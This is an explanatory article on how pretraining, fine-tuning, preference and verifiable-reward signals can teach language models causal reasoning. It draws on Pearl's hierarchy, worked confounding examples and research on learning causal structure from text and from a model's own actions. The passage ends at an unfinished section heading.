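# Training signals for causal reasoning in language models

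## Prediction, action and outcome in causal terms

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Drawing tokens from those probabilities one after another produces the model's output, which may be an answer, a program or advice. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then adjust it with further signals, such as solutions to copy, automatic checks on its answers, or people's judgments of them. Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, for example whether a drug cures a disease, how a price rise would affect sales, or whether a patient who died would have lived under different care. People ask language models these questions and act on the answers, so it matters which training signals can teach a model to answer them correctly.

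In this section, a prediction is a statement by the model about what is or will be true. An action is an output of the model, or a step someone takes because of that output, that can change the world. An outcome is what happens after an action, whether or not the action caused it. If a patient takes a pill and then gets better, the recovery is an outcome, though the pill may not have caused it. The same sentence can be both a prediction and an action. "This bank will fail by Friday" is a prediction, but if enough depositors read it and withdraw their money, it helps cause the failure.

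### Structural causal models

Much of the mathematics comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its basic object is the structural causal model, a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and a random input. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model explains; a function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. Each function has the form

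v ← f(parents of v, u)

where the "parents" are the direct causes. The arrow marks a one-way assignment, as in a computer program. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, shows why an equals sign is too weak. Let x be the severity of a disease, y the severity of a symptom, and y = βx + u. Algebra allows anyone to rewrite this as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom produced the disease. An assignment has no such reversal. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the model into a graph, and the strong claims in that graph lie in the missing arrows: with no arrow from symptom to disease, suppressing the symptom leaves the disease where it was.

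An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to x from outside, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. In the equations, the constant x replaces the function for X, and every other function stays the same. This only makes sense if the functions are independent mechanisms, so that changing one does not change the others. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model, whereas P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where X happened to equal x.

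A game from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how observing a value differs from setting it. Someone rolls two dice out of sight and writes down only their sum X and their difference Y. The difference is zero with probability 1/6. If the sum is 2, both dice show one, so the difference is certainly zero. But if a bystander crosses out the sum and writes 2 over it, which is the intervention do(X = 2), the probability of a zero difference is still 1/6, because changing the written sum doesn't change the dice.

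### A treatment that looks harmful

The sum and the difference are statistically related because the same dice produce both. A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables correlate without one causing the other, and in practice it can lead to the opposite of good advice.

Take a disease that is severe in half of all patients. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without. Among mild cases, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without. For a thousand patients this gives:

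| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The treatment helps in both severe and mild cases, yet overall, treated patients recover less often than untreated ones (58% against 70%). This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises because severity makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely.

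As a structural causal model, the example has three assignments. Severity S comes from outside; treatment T depends on S and chance; recovery R depends on S, T and chance. To find out what would happen if doctors treated everyone, delete the assignment for T and write "treated" instead. Half the patients are still severe, so recovery is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. If doctors treated nobody, it would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. The treatment raises recovery by 15 percentage points. The rule behind this calculation is the adjustment formula:

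P(R | do(T = t)) = Σₛ P(R | T = t, S = s) · P(S = s)

The ordinary conditional probability differs from it only in the weights:

P(R | T = t) = Σₛ P(R | T = t, S = s) · P(S = s | T = t)

Among treated patients, 80% are severe cases, so the ordinary calculation is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. The adjustment formula instead weights each severity group by its share of all patients.

A randomized trial gives the same result, even if the experimenter never records severity. When a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, severity no longer influences that decision, and comparing the two groups directly gives 70% for treated patients and 55% for untreated patients.

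Without a trial, the formula depends on a causal assumption that the table cannot supply. Suppose that a coin flip did decide treatment, and that S is a complication doctors measure afterwards. Every number in the table could be the same, but the table would then mean that treatment raises the share of patients with the complication from 20% to 80%. The right comparison would be the raw one, 58% against 70%, which shows that the treatment is harmful. Adjusting for S would hide the harm. Pearl's back-door criterion is a general test for when adjustment is safe. The variables one adjusts for must not be effects of the treatment, and they must block every path in the graph that links treatment to outcome through an arrow pointing into the treatment. S meets this criterion in the original story, where it is severity, but not if it is an effect of treatment. No amount of extra patient data of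 the same kind would settle which story is true.

A model that has learned the original clinic's records perfectly should predict a 58% chance of recovery for a treated patient of unknown severity. That is a good prediction but a bad basis for deciding whom to treat. Under present practice, 640 patients in a thousand recover. If the clinic took the 58% as a measure of how well the treatment works and stopped using it, 550 would recover.

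### Association, intervention, counterfactual

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) sorts questions of this kind into three levels. Association, P(y | x), concerns what one observation reveals about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns the effect of an action, such as doubling a price. Past sales are a poor guide to this effect because earlier price rises may have happened under different market conditions. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in an observed case had one thing been different, such as whether this headache would have stopped without the aspirin. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is not true. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from a lower level almost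 never determine the answers at a higher one.

Calculating a counterfactual takes three steps, which *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists as abduction, action and prediction. The last two terms have narrower meanings there than the ones defined above. "Action" means an intervention in the equations, and "prediction" means solving them. Take the assignment y ← x + r, where r stands for everything unobserved about the case. In one case x was 1 and y was 4. What would y have been if x had been 2?

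1. Abduction: infer the hidden facts from what was observed. Since 4 = 1 + r, r must be 3.
2. Action: replace the value of x by 2.
3. Prediction: compute y with the same r, which gives 2 + 3 = 5.

Abduction separates this counterfactual question from a question about intervention. If r averages zero across all cases, then setting x to 2 gives an average y of 2. The answer for this case is 5, because its r was unusually high and would have stayed the same.

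In real cases, the evidence rarely determines the hidden facts this precisely. For example, a severe patient at the clinic who was treated and recovered might have recovered anyway. Even a perfect trial on severe patients would give only the two recovery rates, 50% with treatment and 30% without. Pearl attributes the difficulty to the fact that nobody can test the same patient both with and without treatment. From the two rates alone, the chance that she would not have recovered without treatment could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

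A definite answer needs a further assumption about how chance enters, and two recent projects that train language models on computer-generated causal problems make different ones. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) gives each variable a single random number and compares it with a threshold that the variable's causes determine. In the clinic, each severe patient would have one hidden number between 0 and 1, and would recover if it was below 0.5 with treatment or below 0.3 without. Three fifths of those who recover under treatment would then have recovered anyway, so the treatment would have caused the other 40% of recoveries. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws a separate random value for each combination of causes. A patient's recovery with treatment would then carry no information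 about how she would have fared without it, and the treatment would have caused 70% of recoveries among treated severe patients. The records and the results of every possible trial would be the same under both assumptions. A language model trained to give the "correct" counterfactual answer in either setting therefore learns a convention about chance along with any skill at reasoning.

### What each training signal carries

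Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next at each position in a text. The training signal is a record of what people wrote, including tables like the clinic's, trial reports, repair manuals, statistics textbooks and confidently stated errors. The model observes this text and does not intervene in the world, although much of the text describes experiments that people ran.

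Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to reproduce given answers or solutions by maximizing the average log-probability of a chosen answer y given a question x. The training signal reflects the judgment of whoever chose the answers, to the extent that they wrote it down. For their main comparison, Lu and colleagues supply only the final probabilities, while Chen and colleagues supply the full reasoning, which a larger model has rewritten from a symbolic solution into natural prose. Neither form of SFT shows the model which of its own attempts would have failed.

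In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate outputs, developers train a reward model to imitate those judgments, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The training signal therefore reflects what raters approved of, given what they could see at the time. For example, a rater who scores medical advice as soon as the model writes it provides her opinion of the advice but no information about whether the patient recovered.

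Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without using a reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to that of the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model. The value of each pair depends on who or what ranked the answers, which need not be a human. Chen and colleagues produced the better answers by giving a large model the worked solution to follow. For the worse answers, they had the same model solve the problem unaided and kept a wrong attempt. When it made no mistakes, they kept an attempt that was wordy, skipped steps or strayed from the standard solution.

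In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and assigns the reward. The model writes several attempts at a question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In the group-relative variant, "better" means above the average for that question. Lu and colleagues give 80% of the reward for a probability distribution that matches the reference to within 0.01, and 20% for putting the answer in the right form. The reasoning itself receives no reward. The reward is therefore only as reliable as the answer key, and Chen and colleagues print an example in which the key is wrong. In an invented world, a variable called "appearance" is high with probability 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low, and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, for cases with low congestion, high congestion would have made a high appearance more likely.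 It would have made it much less likely, but the printed answer is "yes" because the solution subtracts the two probabilities in the wrong order. If such an item were used in training, the program would reward the wrong answer.

Bareinboim and colleagues pair supervised and unsupervised learning with associational questions and reinforcement learning with interventional ones, but name no kind of machine learning for counterfactuals. The pairing can mislead when applied to RLVR. A model in RLVR tries answers and receives results, so it gets a sort of interventional data, but it is intervening on a grader. If it writes "the drug works" and gets a point, it has tested its answer against the answer key without testing the drug.

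### From context to feedback

To see what a fuller signal would contain, follow a single use of a model from start to finish. A doctor enters a patient's notes: the context. The model produces an output, say a recommendation to treat. The doctor reads it and takes a step, which may or may not follow the recommendation. The patient recovers or does not: the outcome. Somebody may then give feedback, perhaps a rating, perhaps an entry in a medical record that ends up in the training text of a later model. In a line:

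context → model output → person's action → outcome → feedback

The line leaves out some important arrows. Severity affects the model's output through the notes, but it also affects recovery directly. The doctor can see the patient, so her decision depends on more than the model's advice. This is the same problem as the clinic's, one stage earlier. If doctors consult a model mainly about their hardest cases, many bad outcomes will follow its advice, however good the advice is. Scoring the model by raw recovery rates would penalize it for being given harder cases. Measuring the effect of the advice requires either the adjustment formula, with all the relevant facts about the patients on record, or deliberate variation, such as choosing at random between two defensible recommendations.

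Feedback can also come before the outcome. Ratings given on reading a response and checks against an answer key assess only the model's output, though running a program the model has written does reveal a real outcome inside one computer. Pretraining data includes many records of what people did and what followed, but these usually omit some of the influences on their actions. Hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing the real or simulated outcome, is less common and more expensive to collect.

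### Facts, rules and effects of the model's own outputs

"Learning causal structure" can mean at least three things. A model might learn causal facts, such as that aspirin relieves headaches. It might learn rules for causal reasoning, such as adjusting for common causes, not adjusting for consequences of treatment, and inferring the hidden facts of a case before reasoning about a hypothetical change to it. Or it might learn the effects of its own outputs, such as that a doctor who reads its statement "treated patients recover less often" may stop treating patients.

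A model that succeeds at one of these may still fail at the others. It could recite the aspirin fact from a thousand web pages and still be misled by the clinic's table. Chen and colleagues design their problems to help separate knowledge of facts from use of rules. Some problems use real names with plausible relations between them, some use real names with relations drawn at random (for example, traffic congestion has a direct effect on rainfall), and some use meaningless four-letter strings. Remembered facts can help when the relations are plausible, but they mislead when the relations are random, and a model has no facts to remember about the strings.

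Lu and colleagues go further and put the whole structural causal model in the question, with every probability stated, so the solver needs only derivation and arithmetic, not knowledge of the world. This changes the usual order of difficulty. In science, questions about intervention are harder than questions about association because they need knowledge that observation does not supply. When the model is given, association questions usually take more work. An observed value is evidence about its causes, so the solver has to reason backwards, whereas a value set by intervention no longer depends on its causes, so the solver can ignore them. High scores on such problems are evidence of skill with the rules, but not of knowing which drugs work. Because nobody acts on the answers, the scores also don't show whether a model can foresee what a reader will do with them.

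Researchers disagree about which training signals a model needs to learn causal reasoning. Pearl, writing before today's language models, held that passive observation cannot reveal the effects of interventions, "regardless of how big the data". Others argue that a model could learn about these effects from text, because human writing contains many reports by people who did intervene. Researchers also have not settled whether to judge this learning by correct answers to unfamiliar problems, good results when the model acts, or evidence from inside the network that it computes with causes.

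## What a model can learn about causes from text alone

A clinic's records may not show whether its treatment helped, but pretraining text also contains reports of trials. For example, a report might say, "In the randomized trial, more patients recovered if they received …" A model that has learned which drug works will give the right next word a higher probability than a model that has only learned which drug doctors prescribe most. Some words in the training text depend on the results of interventions, so a model can predict those words better by learning the results. This is the main argument that next-word prediction can teach causal reasoning.

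*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a project on learning which experiments to run, argues that models can learn about causes from scientific writing in particular. Each time a model trains on a sentence such as "clamping X₂ breaks the spurious correlation between X₁ and X₃", it becomes more likely to propose a similar intervention in a similar context.

*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) extends the argument to text in general. During training, a model meets the same words in a huge range of contexts and learns which changes in context affect what comes next and which don't. Pietsch compares this to an experimenter who varies the circumstances one by one. The comparison is imperfect because an experimenter decides what to vary and keeps the rest fixed, whereas writers choose their words for their own reasons. As a result, what changes the probability of a word does not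 always change the outcome the word describes. In the clinic's notes, for example, the word "treated" makes "recovered" less likely because doctors mostly treat severe cases.

### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

A model might also learn how to find causes, instead of or as well as learning which causes people have already found. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that a learner that has only read about past experiments could in principle run new ones successfully, provided it can intervene when it is used.

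Suppose the training data are records of an expert who meets a new causal system each time. The expert sets every variable in turn and notes what happens, then uses the results to reach a goal:

do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then the best actions for goal g

A learner can copy a fixed routine of interventions without knowing anything about the new system. It then has to use the results to choose a good action, and passive data can teach this step because no relevant information is missing. This is consistent with Pearl's argument, because the learner's knowledge of the new system still comes from interventions, which it makes after training.

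To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate such an expert in systems of five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new graph, with new strengths for its links. The agent had five steps to experiment and was then told which variable to make as large as possible. Throughout training, D never affected E, even indirectly, though a common cause could make the two correlate. The tests used graphs in which the strongest influence on E ran through D. In one test condition, D was the best variable to set. This was demanding because the network had a separate input and separate actions for each variable, and so no built-in reason to treat D like the others. The network still earned close to the highest possible reward.

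Simple rules of thumb can also earn reward in these systems, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with four of them. One rule repeats the intervention that produced the highest value of the goal variable. Another picks the intervention that changed the goal variable most, and reverses its sign if the variable fell. The last two use only correlations among the observed values, one pair by pair and the other controlling for the remaining variables.

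A made-up example shows how the first two rules can fail. In these systems, a function shrinks every negative value to a fifth of its size. Suppose that E rises by 1.5 for each unit of A and by 2 for each unit of B, and ignore the noise. The agent tries A = 4, which brings E to 6, and B = −4, which brings E to −1.6 after the function shrinks it from −8. Under both rules, the agent would now choose A = 4. The best choice is B = 4, which brings E to 8, but to find it the agent has to work out from the small drop how strongly B affects E. The trained agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of the four rules.

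The strategy for experimenting generalized too. In a task with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant. The agent learned to intervene once on each of those five and leave the others alone, even for sets of variables on which it had never seen an experiment. Follow-up tests confirmed that it had to intervene at test time and could not rely on observation alone.

These results refute the claim that passive training can teach only the causal links present in the data, but they come from very favourable data. Every training episode showed an expert experimenting without error, no episode was repeated, and the graphs were small and had no loops. The expert also acted only on information that the agent could see. When an expert acts on hidden information, an imitator can wrongly treat its own copied actions as evidence about what the expert knew.

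### Explanations, and a test on a language model

Lampinen and colleagues also used a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. One of these features is "correct", but the agent isn't told which, and it earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in that feature. In early rounds, the agent can change an object's features with a magic wand and see whether picking that object earns the reward. During training, the game provided explanations, such as that shape was the correct feature and this object was the only square one. Agents that had to predict these explanations as well as imitate the expert learned the game more easily.

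In another version, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture all at once. The rewards were therefore consistent with three different rules, and more episodes of the same kind would not have helped. But each agent also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature. In tests where each object was unique in a different respect, the agents chose according to the feature in their explanations. Since the rewards fitted all three rules equally well, the explanations alone determined which one an agent learned. Human writing is full of explanations, and they can supply information that is missing from the events they describe. By the same token, a false explanation could teach the wrong rule. (When people write explanations for a model's benefit, these are also a form of human feedback.)

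The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The researchers turned the game into words and put four example games in the prompt. In the examples, the correct feature was always one of the same two, say colour or shape, but in the test game it was the third. Chinchilla could choose which object and feature to change, saw the results, and then made a final choice among three objects. It succeeded with this third feature only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

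This is limited evidence that text prediction alone can produce a model that applies an experimental strategy to a cause it has not seen rewarded. The example games demonstrated the whole procedure, so Chinchilla did not have to come up with the idea of experimenting. The researchers had also picked examples that worked well on the two familiar features, and they used only three prompts per condition. They expect models trained actively to develop more robust causal strategies than models trained passively.

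### Early evidence of causal knowledge

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave early evidence that models had picked up causal facts from text. They tested versions of OpenAI's GPT on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature. The models were highly accurate at identifying which variable in a pair causes the other. According to a survey, *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024), the researchers also tested models on 100 true and false causal relations about neuropathic pain.

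Conventional algorithms for this task look for asymmetries in the measurements, but the language models received only the names of the variables. A model can answer correctly from the name "altitude" because many people have written that it is colder on mountains. Such knowledge is useful, but it tells us little about a pair of variables that nobody has studied. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) similarly thought that the models of the time could answer causal questions from existing knowledge, like a group of domain experts, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily. Other early findings were less favourable. *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024) describes the literature as conflicting and cites a result by Long and colleagues that GPT-3's accuracy depended on how the user worded the relationship.

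*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) objects to the Tübingen result in particular. The collection's compilers do not guarantee that all its answers are correct, and some pairs are obscure. One pairs the week of a measurement with the protein content of a cow's milk that week. Wrong answers in the key should lower the score of a model that knows the real causes, so they don't explain a high score by themselves. But the collection was public, and a model trained on it could reproduce the key, errors included.

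### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

A theorem supports Pearl's claim about passive data. Suppose a structural causal model M\* generates the data. One level of Pearl's hierarchy "collapses" to a lower level if every model that agrees with M\* on all the lower-level probabilities also agrees with it on all the higher-level ones. In that case, the lower-level data would be enough to determine the higher-level probabilities. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that collapse almost never happens, in the sense that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse.

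Every M\*, without exception, has a rival model with the same observational probabilities but different effects of interventions. When the variables in M\* depend on one another, a simple rival has one hidden variable that determines all the visible ones, with no arrows between the visible ones. At the clinic, such a hidden variable could produce severity, treatment and recovery in exactly the proportions of the table, even though treating a patient would make no difference to recovery.

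There are rare exceptions between intervention and counterfactual, such as a system in which X is a fair coin flip and Y copies X.

Answering a question at one level therefore requires knowledge from that level or a higher one, and neither more data from a lower level nor more computation can replace it. The theorem applies to observations without further assumptions, such as the one about severity that justified the adjustment formula at the clinic. Bareinboim and colleagues stress in a footnote that it does not rule out causal inference from observations.

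The theorem also compares levels within a single system of variables, so part of its limit need not apply to text. The variables in a body of text are words. That one sentence tends to follow another is an associational fact about writing, but the sentence may state an interventional fact about medicine: "When a coin flip decided who got the drug, 70% of treated patients recovered, against 55% of the others." A model that learns to complete this sentence correctly has acquired interventional knowledge. Under the theorem, answering interventional questions requires such knowledge, but it can come from any source. Lampinen and colleagues make the same point about scientific papers, where experimental data remain interventional even for someone who only reads about them.

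Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" and formally define a meta structural causal model as one whose observational probabilities answer interventional questions about another model. Their example builds on the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. Suppose we flip three fair coins for each country, one of which stands for national wealth. Chocolate consumption is high if the wealth coin and a second coin both land heads, and the number of laureates is high if the wealth coin and the third coin do. A quarter of countries then have many laureates, but among countries that eat a lot of chocolate the share is half. If every country ate a lot of chocolate, the share with many laureates would stay at a quarter, because chocolate has no effect on prizes. We could not work this out from consumption and prize figures alone, but we could from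 the overall rate and a text that describes the causal graph.

Several limits remain:

- Text cannot report the result of an intervention that nobody has made, so a model that only reads has no such report about a new drug.
- Trial reports leave most counterfactuals open, as with the severe patient at the clinic. People do write counterfactual claims, but these rest on their own assumptions.
- A model must work out which sentences report interventions, and which of those are true. "Treated patients did worse" could come from a trial or from a table like the clinic's.

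### The case that models recite causal facts

Zečević and colleagues accept that text contains causal facts, but argue that language models are "causal parrots" that merely repeat them. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimized the training error. To prove this, they write, one would have to identify the causal facts in the training data, show that they were the best answers by the training objective, and show that models give them. They consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only what models answer.

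The models were GPT-3, Luminous and OPT, all from 2022 or earlier, with GPT-4 added later. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-3 got all 20 right. GPT-4 got them all right without examples, though the researchers warn that an earlier version of the questions may have been in its training data. They also asked the models to reconstruct six known causal graphs from the variables' names, with mixed results. GPT-3's graphs changed substantially with the wording of the question.

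One of their results fits poorly with the conjecture. A set of 15 short chains included six with invented things, such as a "Quab" or a "Blaong". Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered all six correctly and made its two mistakes on chains that involved real concepts, where outside knowledge could interfere. GPT-4 was not repeating a fact about Quabs, since no encyclopedia states what they cause. It may have learned the pattern "if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z" from text, but applying a learned pattern to new names, as students often do with a logic textbook, is different from reciting a fact.

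More recent results on harder questions give the recitation view better support. *Caliper* (2026) takes questions from three causal reasoning benchmarks and replaces the meaningful variable names with placeholders, leaving the causal graph and the probabilities unchanged. A model that reasoned only from the structure would do equally well on both versions. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark counted, and the models included frontier systems from 2024 to 2026. So current models still get some of their right answers from associations with the variable names. Because these models had received instruction training after pretraining, the result doesn't isolate what they learned from text prediction.

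### Training on text from invented worlds

When a model is trained on real text, nobody knows exactly which causal facts it has seen. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, from 2026, avoids this problem by using an invented world. The researchers generate a causal system with a known graph, in which each variable is true or false and a logical rule determines its value from its causes. They turn observations of the system into text and fine-tune language models on it. They then test the models on simple predictions, associations, and the results of interventions, and vary the mix of training data to see which abilities each mix produces.

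The models learned individual causal mechanisms and handled changed distributions when their training had included some examples from those distributions. They had trouble combining known links into new chains, handling scenarios with a new structure, and transferring knowledge from one type of question to another. The researchers conclude that current models learn local causal information but don't build an accurate causal model of the whole.

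The failure on chains is the most informative of these because it does not follow from the theorem. A model that has separately learned the rule from A to B and the rule from B to C has enough information to work out what setting A does to C. If it still fails, the problem is how it stores or uses the rules. However, these failures appeared after fine-tuning on a small invented world. A model may combine facts better when it has seen them during pretraining in thousands of documents, worded differently and alongside explanations.

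In *Evidence-Type Competition*, a company preprint, Xun (2026) trained small networks (about 26 million parameters) from scratch on numerical records instead of prose. In the 50 test worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder makes the two correlate negatively. Each network saw four records from a world and had to predict Y after an intervention on X. A network trained and tested with records of interventions on X got the direction right in 41 worlds and reversed it in 4. With purely observational records, the direction was right in 7 worlds and reversed in 29. With two records of each kind, it was right in 18 and reversed in 19.

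The purely observational result is unsurprising, since nothing in those records reveals the confounder. The mixed case is more informative about the learner. Two noisy interventions are weak evidence, but doubling them to four while keeping the observational records did not solve the problem (4 of 8 worlds right), whereas removing the observational records from the input did (7 of 9). These are small numbers from one unreviewed study. In a version with 0.93 billion parameters, the mixed network still reversed the direction more often than the network that saw only interventions, but even the latter predicted almost no effect in 33 of 50 worlds. Still, the result is directly relevant to learning from text, because ordinary writing mixes correlations and trial results, often about the same drug, whereas Lampinen and colleagues trained on clean records of experiments.

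### What would decide the rest

The evidence rules out the extreme version of each position. Passive training can teach a network to discover and use a causal link that was absent from its data, so the theorem does not show that text prediction is hopeless, and the strict version of the parrot conjecture is too strong. But nobody has shown that ordinary pretraining is sufficient for reliable causal reasoning. Chinchilla's success depended on carefully chosen examples, and the controlled studies of 2026 found that models failed on problems even when they had relevant information. It is unclear whether those failures come from the training objective or from too little text of the right kind.

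An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would pretrain models from scratch on ordinary prose about many invented worlds, where hidden confounders often make correlations misleading. Each model would learn from one of four bodies of text, all the same length. The first would contain only observations, the second would add reports of interventions, and the third would also add explanations. The fourth, a control, would keep the intervention reports but swap their results between worlds, so that the style stayed the same but the causal information was wrong.

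Some of the test questions would then be about effects reported in the text, which a model could answer by repeating what it had read. Others would be about unreported effects that follow from a chain of reported ones. In a new world, a model could request interventions before answering, or would receive only observations that leave the answer open, in which case it should say so. If the recitation view is right, true intervention reports should help only with the effects they state. If Lampinen and colleagues are right about language models generally, the benefit should extend to unreported effects and new worlds, and should grow with the number of worlds in training. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether a failure on chains shrinks with scale. If it did not, even when the text included every necessary link and good explanations, that would be strong evidence that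 next-word prediction needs to be combined with another training signal.

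## The case for training a model to tell its actions from its observations

During pretraining, a model reads only text that other people wrote. In use, it also reads its own output, because each token it produces joins the context for the next one. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) argue that a model which treats its own words like everyone else's will draw false conclusions from them, which they call "delusions". In their example, an imagined fast-food assistant guesses that there are cheeseburgers on the menu. A customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos, but when he asks again, the assistant goes back to cheeseburgers.

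Better prediction doesn't solve this problem. Even a model that predicts its training data perfectly can have it.

### Two doors

Suppose a prize is behind door A or door B with equal probability, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right door. (Ortega and colleagues use two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog.) A model learns from transcripts that record only which door the expert opened and what was there. In every transcript, the prize is behind the door the expert opened. When predicting what the expert will find after opening A, the model is therefore right to be certain that it is the prize.

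Now the model has to choose a door itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each door a probability of ½ and draws A. Its real chance of winning is 50%. But once "opened A" is in its context, it predicts that it will win with probability 1, as it would have if it had drawn B.

Let θ be the door with the prize and a the door opened. Conditioning on the action uses Bayes' rule:

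P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′), where the sum runs over both doors θ′

When a and θ are both A, this is (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1. When the model chooses without knowing θ, however, the choice carries no information about θ, and the right formula is the one for an intervention:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½

The two predictions about the prize then differ only in their weights, as they did at the clinic:

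P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = ½

The hidden location is a confounder because it determines both the expert's choice and the result. The second formula depends on knowing that. If a stagehand put the prize behind whichever door someone opened, the transcripts would look the same, but certainty about finding the prize would be justified.

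In ordinary text, θ can be anything the writer knew and the reader can't see. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author have often seen the title page, so in human writing the name is good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model may treat its own guess as equally good evidence in the sentences that follow, even though it had no such information.

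### How a failure can raise confidence

Over several steps, the error can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator starts with a probability of 1/5 for each arm being the best. After it has pulled an arm and seen a result o, the two ways of updating are:

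Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This result is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, so the probability that it is the best should fall, and under the second formula it drops from 20% to about 8%. The first formula also counts the pull itself as evidence. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best. This outweighs the bad result, so the probability rises to 33% even though the imitator won nothing.

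Two of three simulated runs of twenty pulls with the first formula settled on a wrong arm. With the second formula, all three runs ended up mostly pulling the best arm. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why the first formula can get stuck.

Suppose a user writes the first and third words of a sentence and the model writes the second. If the model treats its own word as an intervention, it still needs that word to continue the sentence, but it shouldn't use the word to infer what the user had in mind.

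### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A trained network can't apply the second formula directly, because it receives a string of tokens and has no separate input for θ. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training data so that ordinary prediction gives the interventional answer. Each training episode goes as follows:

1. The trainer draws a hidden fact θ at random and shows it to the expert, but not to the model.
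2. The model computes a probability for each action and draws its own action a, which goes into the history.
3. The expert, who knows θ, names the action ā that it would take at this point. The model's loss is −log P(ā | history), so it pays for giving the expert's choice a low probability, whatever it drew itself. The trainer then discards ā. This is the counterfactual signal, because nobody carries out the expert's action.
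4. The world responds to a, the action that the model really took. The loss on the result o is −log P(o | history, a). This is the factual signal.
5. The history now contains a and o, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

In the door example, the model opens A equally often wherever the prize is, so the prize follows A in only half of the new records. The factual signal therefore pushes the predicted chance of finding the prize behind A down to ½. If the model finds nothing behind A and gets another turn, the expert names B, and the counterfactual signal teaches the model to switch. Ortega and colleagues prove that a network flexible enough to minimize both losses ends up treating its past actions as interventions and its past observations as evidence.

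This method requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available during training to respond to situations that the model's mistakes have created. Recorded demonstrations can't replace this expert, because if the model opens A in an episode where the expert opened B, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer could look for another record that starts with A, but the hidden fact may be different there. Recording every possible sequence would not help, because the same confounder affected all of them. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem, which they think needs assumptions about the hidden factor.

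An older method, DAgger, also has an expert label the situations that a learner reaches. It is meant to prepare the learner for situations missing from the demonstrations, so a perfect imitator would gain little from it. But when the expert has information that is hidden from the learner, even a perfect imitator needs the expert's labels.

### A teacher that already knows the answer

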